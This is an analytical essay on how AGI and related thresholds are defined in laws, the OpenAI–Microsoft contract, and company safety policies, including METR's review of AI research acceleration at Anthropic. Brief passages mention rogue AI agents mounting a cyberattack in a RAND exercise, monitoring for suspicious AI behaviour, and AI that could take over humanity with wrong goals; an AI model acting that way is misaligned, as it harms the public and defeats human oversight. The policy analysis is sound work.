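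This target has the advantage of describing a process rather than comparing AI with human intelligence. But AI's role in research grows gradually, from correcting an engineer's code to choosing the experiments, and a law would have to set a threshold somewhere in that range. Sarma and colleagues suggest two observable signs that governments should revise plans based on slow progress: AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks by themselves, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. METR's figure of 27 hours, a little over three working days, is well short of the first. The second requires a way to measure the share of research that AI automates, and a company that wanted to stay below half could probably find a measure that kept it there. Such signs are precise enough for planning, where an early alarm does little harm, but a criminal law would need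 a stricter definition and access to companies' internal records.

Fortune reports that the Sanders bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Neither it nor the Hawley–Blumenthal bill had become law by early December 2026, so the European and Californian thresholds remained the main binding definitions in this area. Companies also set their own thresholds, based on what a model can do.

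### How officials use the word

The definition of AGI can affect policy even when no statute contains the term. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants act as senior American officials in a crisis involving advanced AI. In one scenario, which RAND ran four times, they held a mock meeting of the National Security Council's leading members and had to advise on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, in *Infinite Potential*). A later scenario, about an accidentally released virus that AI had helped to create, involved 119 officials, analysts and other experts in ten sessions (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, in *Infinite Potential*).

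The clearest evidence about definitions comes from a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential* that participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had to respond to an "AGI", and that their estimate depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures.

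No common definition of AGI includes a decisive strategic advantage. The argument that AGI would provide one depends on a fast takeoff and a lead that rivals can't copy. An official who treats the advantage as part of what AGI means may overlook those premises and recommend emergency measures against a system that only does office work as well as a typical employee. Another official, who takes AGI to mean that kind of office system, may recommend retraining programmes in response to an intelligence report about a system that can break into foreign military networks. A chair could prevent both mistakes by asking what the system can do, who else has it and how soon a rival could match it.

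Richard Girven, who works on the exercises, describes their goal in an essay as "not prediction but preparedness". The exercises are good at finding gaps in a government's plans, such as a decision that no official has the authority to make quickly. They can also reveal confusions that a questionnaire would miss, because participants have to explain themselves to colleagues who disagree. They do not show how likely a scenario is, and a recommendation made in an afternoon with nothing at stake may differ from a real one.

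They also do not show that the definitions caused the recommendations. Participants brought their own definitions, so someone who already favoured a race with China may have preferred a definition that made racing look necessary. RAND could test this by assigning definitions at random, as Grace and colleagues did with their survey questions. Half the groups would receive a briefing that defined AGI as software able to do most office work. The other half would receive the same scenario, but with AGI defined as a system better than the top experts at everything. The test would need many sessions because people in one room influence one another, so 119 participants in ten groups provide closer to ten independent results than 119.

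## Definitions in contracts and company safety policies

Lawmakers have mostly avoided making anything depend on the word "AGI", but a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on it for almost seven years, with billions of dollars at stake. Developers' safety policies name more specific thresholds, and Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met one of them.

### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the wording changed from then on. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The public definition of AGI came from OpenAI's charter and was about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and OpenAI's board would decide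 whether AGI had been achieved, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

This gave OpenAI a reason to call a system AGI early, and Microsoft a reason to deny it. Even without a declaration, the possibility of one strengthened OpenAI's position whenever the two companies renegotiated. But OpenAI also needed Microsoft's money and computers, which made a doubtful declaration risky. Outsiders could also have an interest in what counted as AGI. Elon Musk, a co-founder who later sued OpenAI, claimed in court filings that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. If a court had agreed, Microsoft's licence might not have covered GPT-4.

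A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which The Information reported in December 2024, added a financial test. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test is a poor measure of whether a system meets the charter's definition. A program that only chose advertisements could pass if it was profitable enough, while a system that did every office job might fail if competitors sold equally good ones and drove prices down to cost. The test makes more sense as a commercial term, since it protected Microsoft's rights until OpenAI could pay the investors in full.

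The financial test changed what each company had reason to argue. OpenAI would have had to argue that its systems could earn $100 billion, and it could make that case before earning the money because the test required only the ability to earn it. Microsoft would have had to argue that they couldn't, which would have made its own investment look less valuable. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) observe in *Pathways to AGI* that such a threshold can reward delay, ambiguity and changing definitions even when the technology stays the same.

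In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. They also made less of their agreement depend on that declaration. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its exclusive rights and OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would still end at AGI. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

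A lot of money still depended on the panel's decision. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, a verified declaration would save it $10 billion a year. Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI, so it would recover about $2.7 billion of that as an owner and still be $7.3 billion worse off (ignoring taxes and the timing of payments). The panel made a self-serving declaration less likely to succeed, but the announcement didn't include the members' names or the test they would use. It also mentioned only declarations by OpenAI, so OpenAI could wait for a favourable moment.

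In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but two months later they amended their agreement and removed most of the definition's practical effects. Under the terms Microsoft published on 27 April, its licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the journalist Mary Jo Foley, in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026), both take this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. OpenAI (2026) gave greater predictability as one reason for the change.

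The agreement now relies on dates and a cap on payments, so neither company has a reason to argue about how intelligent a system is. When OpenAI's president welcomed people to "the AGI era" that September, the remark no longer threatened Microsoft's revenue, though a year earlier lawyers might have had to consider whether it counted as a declaration of AGI.

### Named abilities instead of AGI

A safety policy also has to specify when a company's obligations change. Most developers' policies do this with *capability thresholds*, which name specific dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the precautions each one requires. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only if the required safeguards were in place.

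The thresholds for automating AI research come closest to the older idea of an intelligence explosion. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, *or* the company observes or expects AI to double the pace of progress | Goals for security, monitoring and alignment testing, with progress described in risk reports |
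| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, *or* a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security, and a safety review before wide use, including inside Google |
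| Google DeepMind, automation | A model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same, with stricter security |

If AI doubled a company's pace of progress for a year, that would meet Anthropic's threshold. It would probably also meet Google DeepMind's threshold for acceleration, depending on what "substantially" means. It would fall far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, although OpenAI would probably have passed its "High" threshold well before then.

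*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out several parts of Anthropic's condition about pace. One year must bring as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. The company must compare the pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a company that simply bought twice as many chips would not qualify. Finally, continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. This requirement brings the feedback loop into the definition and excludes a one-off doubling that then levels out.

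### Faster researchers and faster progress

The policy distinguishes doubling progress from doubling researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra shows how far apart these can be:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If each had contributed half of past progress and compute kept growing at the old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
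2. Researchers need computers for experiments as well as time to think. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the speed of research is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). To go three times as fast on the same computers, a company would need nine times the labour, and to go twice as fast it would need four times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times.

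In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic could therefore describe the same situation as a twelvefold, eightfold or twofold acceleration, but only the twofold figure measures the quantity in its threshold.

### Anthropic's November decision

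In August 2026 Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate of just under two and calling a factor above two "plausible". METR, which read the private version, calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not.

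METR published a broader study on 5 November, after its staff had spent eleven weeks examining data on Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, and had interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

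The estimate depends on choices that the policy's wording doesn't settle. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), including more of Anthropic's recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025.

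Anthropic announced its own decision on 10 November, in a filing for its planned sale of shares. It said it had met the threshold because of the future models it expected and the general pace of its research, and it explicitly did not rely on its observations of current models. A day earlier, in the document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, while the filing was about the direction of the company's research.

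The decision did not stop any work. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Under its policy, the company plans to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would record critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of whether models are safe. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them on its own.

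### If only observed effects counted

Without the words "or expect", Anthropic's stated reason would not have been enough, and the company would have had to decide whether the acceleration it had already measured amounted to a doubling. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that it did. Someone else could object that 1.9 is less than 2, or that the policy also requires comparison with the fastest earlier period, which METR's baseline may not be. The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data can't show which side is right.

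A test based on observed effects also reacts late. Suppose progress suddenly becomes twice as fast, and a company compares the average pace of the last twelve months with the old rate. The average is only 1.25 times the old rate after three months and 1.5 times after six. It reaches twice the old rate after a full year, by which time the company has made two years' worth of progress at the old rate. In its filing, Anthropic acknowledges that much of its evidence consists of lagging indicators, and that it has in the past recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards.

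Expectations are harder for outsiders to examine than a measured factor of 1.9 when the forecasts behind them are not public. In the filing, the company doesn't specify which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic also redacted forecasts for future models from METR's study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

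The early test still seems better for Anthropic's policy, because a false alarm mainly leads to extra monitoring and security work. A false alarm would be far more disruptive under a rule like OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, which halts development. A company with such a rule would have a strong reason to conclude that its expectations fell just short of the threshold, much as Microsoft once had a reason to conclude that AGI had not arrived.

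### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

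The steady index is fairly close to what METR measured at Anthropic, since both track models' capabilities over time. The companies could have been progressing at different rates, but they used different indexes, and METR's result fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it added other developers' models. METR considered whether this drop occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. A fair comparison would put both companies' models, including unreleased ones, on one index with one baseline period.

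The 88 per cent figure measures something else, since an engineer who directs ten AI agents may contribute to every change and still finish the work much faster than before. A steady index also doesn't show that AI contributes little. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. This may reconcile the October report with a November interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

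Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold concerns acceleration that has already happened, so a steady index is good evidence that the company has not reached it. Under Anthropic's wording, Google DeepMind would also have to say what it expected from its next models. Anthropic's measured acceleration might well have counted as "substantial" under Google DeepMind's policy without any forecast.

### Who can move a threshold?

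A company that writes its own threshold can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic has changed its policy at least twice in ways that matter here. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, described the doubling as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers said the wording could be clearer, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gave a new definition on 2 April. Anthropic called the update minor, but clarity on this point is important because Cotra's figures imply that a company would double its researchers' productivity long before it doubled its progress.

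The larger change was to what the company must do when a model reaches a threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy required particular safeguards at each capability level and included a commitment to pause development. Since version 3.0, reaching the research threshold has instead meant pursuing the goals in a published roadmap. A company can therefore weaken a threshold by changing what it requires, even if its definition stays the same.

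Some people felt misled. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky's post about the new version, recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment to which outsiders should hold the company. Karnofsky had already addressed this kind of complaint, saying that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. His account of the text is fair, but it means the policy could not bind the company when keeping a promise would have put it at the greatest disadvantage.

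The best defence of written thresholds is that people can see when they change. Anthropic publishes successive versions of its policy, and Zinner compared three versions of its filing and noticed that the last had dropped a sentence saying no current model exceeded the threshold. Outsiders can also criticise specific claims. METR (2026) objected in May that Anthropic's argument for low risk did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. By contrast, the $100 billion test for AGI was secret until journalists obtained the documents, so the public could not have known if the companies had changed it.

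People who notice a change to a definition can't necessarily prevent it, and even a stable definition is of limited use if outsiders can't check how a company applies it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that developers monitor the automation of AI research in standardized ways, but warn that companies may not want to be the first to share their figures. To address this, they suggest industry agreements or government help with sharing. A common format would have made it much easier to tell whether Anthropic and Google DeepMind disagreed about the pace of progress or had measured it differently.

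## Choosing better concepts: a worked example

A company can write whatever threshold suits its own policy, but a government has a harder choice. It could base its threshold on AGI, transformative AI, a count of operations or a specific ability. Conceptual engineering, which judges concepts by how well they serve a purpose, suggests stating what the threshold is for, listing what that purpose requires, and comparing the candidates against those requirements.

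### A precedent: the concept of AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, used this method to decide which research should count as AI safety. They compared three accounts:

- *Safety*: research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI.
- *Catastrophic*: research on catastrophic risks from future AI.
- *Engineering*: research that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

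They wanted the concept to explain what the field's central projects have in common and to help reduce the harm AI causes. They argue that the safety account does best at both. A language model can explain how to make a bomb and produce hate speech because its training text contained both. A field devoted only to catastrophes would separate these problems and ignore experts who know about their shared cause. The engineering account would leave out theoretical work, such as arguments about whether AI agents would have reasons to seek power.

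The wording of the question partly determines the result. If the job is to reduce harm from AI, the definition "research that aims to reduce harm from AI" is almost certain to come out best. The argument also assumes that a broadly defined field would support each project on its merits, but in practice a narrow label might protect unfashionable work on rare disasters. A fairer test would describe the job without using the wording of any candidate definition, and would compare the definitions on more than one job.

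Harding and Kirk-Giannini also use Haslanger's distinction between a *manifest* concept, which people believe they are applying, and an *operative* one, which actually guides their decisions. In OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, the charter's definition of AGI was the manifest concept, while the $100 billion profit test was closer to an operative one. Anyone improving a concept should check which of the two they are improving.

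### A trigger for government action

Suppose a government wants a rule that tells it to act before a dangerous capability spreads, for instance by making a company protect its model from thieves. A good trigger has to meet five requirements:

- *Relevance*: it goes off when the danger is near.
- *Early warning*: officials can observe it before the capability spreads.
- *Resistance to gaming*: a company can't easily stay below it on paper.
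- *Neutrality*: it doesn't assume that change will be sudden, that one system will dominate or that AI will have its own goals.
- *Clarity*: officials understand what it means.

The criteria need to include relevance, even if it seems obvious, because otherwise the best trigger would be a calendar date, which is easy to observe, impossible to game, neutral and clear.

For this comparison, AGI is a system that matches skilled adults at most cognitive tasks, and transformative AI is AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster. The compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations. The named capability is automated AI research, meaning AI that can do the work of a leading company's research staff. The ratings are judgments, and others might disagree with some of them.

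| Requirement | AGI | Transformative AI | Compute threshold | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good |
| Early warning | Fair | Poor | Good | Fair |
| Resistance to gaming | Poor | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Neutrality | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Clarity | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good |

AGI rates poorly on relevance because a model could help someone build a weapon while failing at much ordinary office work. The term is easy to game because a company can choose among tests that give very different results. It is less clear than it sounds, since officials in RAND's exercises all knew the term but took it to mean different things. Transformative AI is hard to game because no company can fake a national growth rate, but the growth that would confirm it appears years too late.

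Automated AI research gets only "fair" for neutrality. Its definition assumes nothing about speed, but a government would probably choose it because of the disputed idea that automated research leads to an intelligence explosion. It gets "fair" for early warning because evaluators can test a model before release but not before training.

If "good" is worth two points and "fair" one, automated AI research and the compute threshold tie at seven, transformative AI gets four and AGI gets two. These totals are misleading because a trigger that goes off too late is useless, even if it is hard to game. A better rule is to reject any candidate that rates "poor" on relevance or early warning. Automated AI research then ranks first because it is more relevant than the compute threshold, which ranks second. AGI ranks third because evaluators can at least test for it before a model's release, and transformative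 AI ranks last.

The two leading candidates work better together. The government could use the compute threshold to decide which models to test for the capability. But this would miss a small model that could design a virus and do nothing else, so the government would need to name several capabilities and have some way to examine models below the threshold.

### The same candidates in a finance ministry

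A finance ministry planning pensions, taxes and schools for the next thirty years needs a concept that describes the economy, covers any kind of AI that could change it, and still means the same thing decades later. The ministry revises its plan regularly, so the concept doesn't have to trigger action on an exact date. Gaming is also less of a concern, because companies aren't fined when the forecast changes.

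| Requirement | AGI | Transformative AI | Compute threshold | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes economic change | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Covers all the AI that matters | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Keeps its meaning for decades | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair |
| Fits the ministry's own statistics | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor |

Transformative AI moves from last place to first, and AGI comes second. Automated AI research falls to third, although it might still give the ministry a few years' notice of faster growth. The compute threshold comes last because a figure chosen today would soon be meaningless. On recent trends, the computation a leading company can afford would grow about 550,000-fold in ten years.

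*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 proposal for judging claims about AGI, gives a general reason to expect such reversals. A definition meant to control risk should trigger early, even if that means some false alarms. One meant for forecasting should follow measurable trends, and one meant only to give different groups a shared vocabulary can be vague.

Even the winning concept leaves out something the ministry needs. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the economic results of automation depend on how many tasks AI can soon take over, how well it does them, and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are. If factory permits are still hard to get, for example, people with scarce abilities may capture most of the gains. Those gains may go to datacenter owners instead if AI removes the bottlenecks.

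These cases can have the same growth rate. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30 per cent and all other income at 15 per cent, and its national income doubles from 100 to 200. The government collects 48 if wages remain at 60 per cent of income, but only 39 if they fall to 30 per cent. The ministry should therefore plan for different wage shares as well as different growth rates. Even very capable AI may not bring transformative growth, so if the ministry waited for growth to reach the threshold, it could miss large changes in employment.

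### Sharpen, split, replace or drop

A government that finds "AGI" unsuitable for a job has four options.

It can *sharpen* the term, keeping the word but giving it an exact meaning, as the ten-domain score does. This keeps a word that people already use in public debate, but they also go on using it in its old senses. Thomasson gives the example of "depression", which the American manual of mental disorders defines for doctors and insurers. The everyday meaning survives, so people have to say "clinical depression" when they mean the manual's. "Bipolar disorder" avoided this problem because it had no competing everyday meaning. If a law defined "AGI", the term would probably end up with two meanings, as "depression" did, one used in court and another in the news.

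It can *split* the term into several milestones, as RAND does when it dates capability, deployment and social effects separately. This helps with planning because each ministry can follow the milestone that affects it. The drawback is that people may quote only one of the dates, as most papers did with the survey's separate forecasts for every task and every occupation.

It can *replace* the term with a new name, such as Amodei's "powerful AI", or with a list of abilities. In the collection by Burgess and colleagues, Cappelen warns that a new word loses the effects of the old one. He notes that most of the Coca-Cola company's value lies in its brand name. Similarly, many supporters of same-sex marriage would have rejected a new word that carried the same legal rights. "Automated AI research" will attract less attention than "AGI", which is probably an advantage when writing a regulation,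 though not when giving a speech.

Finally, it can *drop* the concept for that job without replacing it. The finance ministry would lose little by leaving compute thresholds out of its plan. Dropping "AGI" from all official language would be harder, because companies keep announcing it and ministers have to answer questions about it.

These options can coexist. A security agency could replace the term "AGI" with a list of capabilities, a finance ministry could split it into milestones, and a minister could keep using it in speeches.

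### No clear finish line

The best case for replacement comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*. It describes AI's abilities as "jagged", meaning a system can be excellent at one task and bad at another that people find easier. In 2024, models could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". AI might automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes. Since the abilities won't all arrive together, there is "no clear finish line" for AGI, and a system could threaten national security well before it qualified.

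The paper therefore proposes basing policy on three capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development. Each gives officials something specific to test for and a reason to care about the result.

The examples of folding clothes and driving count only against definitions of AGI that include physical work. But uneven abilities are a problem for purely cognitive definitions too, as GPT-5's ten-domain profile showed. Hendrycks later led the team that produced this profile. That is consistent with his earlier position, because a score can describe a system's overall progress without indicating when a government should act.

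Naming capabilities narrows the disputes but doesn't end them. "Expert-level" still requires someone to choose the experts, and a government that waited for "fully autonomous" research would have too little time to prepare. A list also covers only the dangers its writers have thought of. The paper acknowledges this problem for weapons, predicting that AI will produce some that nobody can yet foresee.

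The paper's treatment of superintelligence is less convincing. It treats the term as more useful than AGI, but defines it in one place by "nearly all cognitive tasks" and in another by "virtually all tasks". The second definition would include folding clothes, a requirement the paper criticizes in definitions of AGI. A very high bar does make uneven abilities less of a problem, because even the system's weaker abilities would mostly exceed a person's. But the paper expects states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks dominance through AI. States would have to recognize such a project before it succeeded, so they would need a sign that appears before superintelligence, such as automated AI research.

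### The case for a vague word

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) defends terms like AGI by comparing them to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers who see the cloud from below can sensibly plan for it by bringing ropes, because they won't be able to see far inside it, and cameras for the view from above. As they climb, a faint haze thickens so slowly that they can't say exactly when they entered the cloud. The concept of a cloud was still useful to them, but much more so from a distance.

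By this reasoning, "AGI" was useful when people needed to discuss very capable AI before it existed. It was least useful for deciding what to do next in late 2026, when informed people disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. A shared term can help people raise a topic, but to make decisions they still need to say which system they mean.

Ord plans around the point at which AI could cause dramatic changes to civilization. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, AI that has made half of people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. A commenter objected that these could happen at different times and that each is vague. People might argue for years, for instance, about whether AI "could" take over.

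Ord agreed, but said he knew of no exact definition that would serve the same purpose, which is to estimate a deadline for work on AI's dangers. An exact target can draw attention to irrelevant details. Someone forecasting when AI could replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs has to consider whether people will keep the last few for reasons of legal responsibility or personal relationships, which has no bearing on the deadline. This is a good defence of vague terms in private planning, but not in a legal trigger, because a company and a regulator have opposite interests in how to interpret them.

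### A rival procedure

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes a different way to compare definitions. It fixes one job, settling public claims that AGI has arrived, and rates each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- Does the definition lead to a test whose result competent people would accept?
- Does it require breadth?
- Does it state whether the system has to be autonomous?
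- Does it specify the standard of comparison?
- Does the same rule give comparable results over time?

The procedure then adds a governance audit, which records who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who decides whether a system qualifies, whether outsiders can check or appeal the decision, and who can change the rule. The audit gives no total score because a total could hide the disagreements the audit is meant to expose.

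None of the definitions it examines rates "high" on all five criteria. The definition in OpenAI's charter rates "partial" on all of them. *Levels of AGI* rates high on breadth and autonomy. The ten-domain score and Chollet's definition rate high on testing, breadth and the standard of comparison. A definition that requires only that AI outperform people on some set of tasks rates partial on testing and low on the other four.

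The paper then applies these definitions to a typical claim, that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only the outperformance definition supports this claim, because it lets the speaker choose the tasks. The claim uses the same demanding comparison as the ten-domain score, a well-educated adult, but omits the score's requirement that AI match that adult in every domain.

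The verdicts are out of date because they rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry solved only 24 per cent of one set of ARC puzzles. One author also chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and gave the ratings, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would give the same ratings. The ratings for the two jobs above have the same weakness. A government could reduce it by asking several officials to rate the candidates separately and then discuss only the ratings on which they differ.

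The rival procedure would also be a poor way to choose a trigger. Narrower definitions score lower under it, so automated AI research would score low, although a trigger works better when it is narrow. The procedure's audit, however, would improve any choice of concept. For Anthropic's threshold on AI research, the audit would show that the company wrote the rule, decides whether it has met the threshold and can revise the rule, while METR can review the decision but not overturn it.

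### Does redefinition change the subject?

Strawson objected to Carnap that someone who replaces an everyday concept with an exact one is no longer answering the original question. A committee seems to do this if it is asked to find out whether AGI is near but reports on automated AI research instead.

Cappelen, in the collection by Burgess and colleagues, replies that people can talk about the same topic even when their words differ somewhat in meaning. If one person means that Jill is smart compared with her classmates, and another means that she is smart compared with people in general, we can still often report that both said Jill is smart. Similarly, people can be talking about families both before and after the meaning of "family" changes.

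This is a fair account of conversation, but it also explains how confusion about AGI spreads. Two forecasters can both talk about AGI but mean different events, which they expect 27 years apart. They can still debate the topic, but people using a forecast or a law need to agree on which event it refers to.

For a government trigger, changing the subject may be harmless or even desirable, because the government wants to prevent a danger and can do so without discovering what AGI really is. The objection is stronger when the new concept keeps the old name, as in the Sanders bill's ban on "superintelligence".

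### Who controls a word?

Cappelen also argues that reformers can't reliably predict or control what a word will mean, which is a problem for his own field. On his view, meaning depends on how the word was introduced, how it passed from speaker to speaker and other facts that nobody fully knows. He points out that even the American legal system failed to change the ordinary meaning of "person" when it treated corporations as persons.

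Thomasson is more optimistic. She treats words as tools with rules of use, and draws on research into how social rules change. People can change these rules through public argument, official decisions or the example of a few trendsetters, provided the new rule isn't too far from the old one. Calling a corporation a "person" was too far from ordinary use to catch on with the public, but it still gave companies a new legal standing. "Homophobia", which a psychologist introduced in 1969, did catch on. People could easily understand it from its parts, and it helped them see hostility to gay people, rather than homosexuality, as the problem.

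The history of AI terms partly supports both. Open Philanthropy introduced "transformative AI" with a written definition, and within a few years other people were using it for much smaller changes. But the EU has given "general-purpose AI model" a meaning that companies must follow whatever the public thinks it means. A government can therefore control a term's meaning well enough to use it as a trigger, because only officials, companies and courts need to apply the definition. It has much less control over a word it wants the public to use, so a minister who talks about AGI should give the definition each time.

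### Definitions that suit the powerful

Thomasson's answer raises another objection, because people with authority are best placed to change how a word is used. When the head of an AI company announces that AGI has arrived, others start using the term the same way. Thomasson acknowledges that a word can serve a function without benefiting everyone and cites work showing that informal authority over language depends on social position.

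Powerful people also shape the definitions that nobody examines, so leaving existing definitions alone doesn't solve this problem. The audit in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* at least makes these people's interests visible. The paper also applies the audit to itself, and discloses that its author would benefit professionally if a government adopted its recommendations.

Visibility doesn't stop a company from rewriting its own rule, so a government trigger needs a division of roles. One body could write the threshold and another could decide whether a model has crossed it. Any revision could be recorded publicly and apply only to later models. Moving all these powers from a company to a ministry would not be enough, because a government racing a rival might choose a threshold that its own companies never cross.

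The problem is worse for countries without a leading AI company. According to figures the paper cites, nineteen Latin American countries produce about 6.6 per cent of world output but receive about 1.12 per cent of global investment in AI. Such countries mostly adopt thresholds written elsewhere, along with the priorities behind them. The paper suggests that they could join the bodies that set standards, or adopt a foreign threshold while keeping enough expertise to test it, publish objections and refuse a revision. Training a few dozen specialists to do this would cost far less than building a competitive AI industry.
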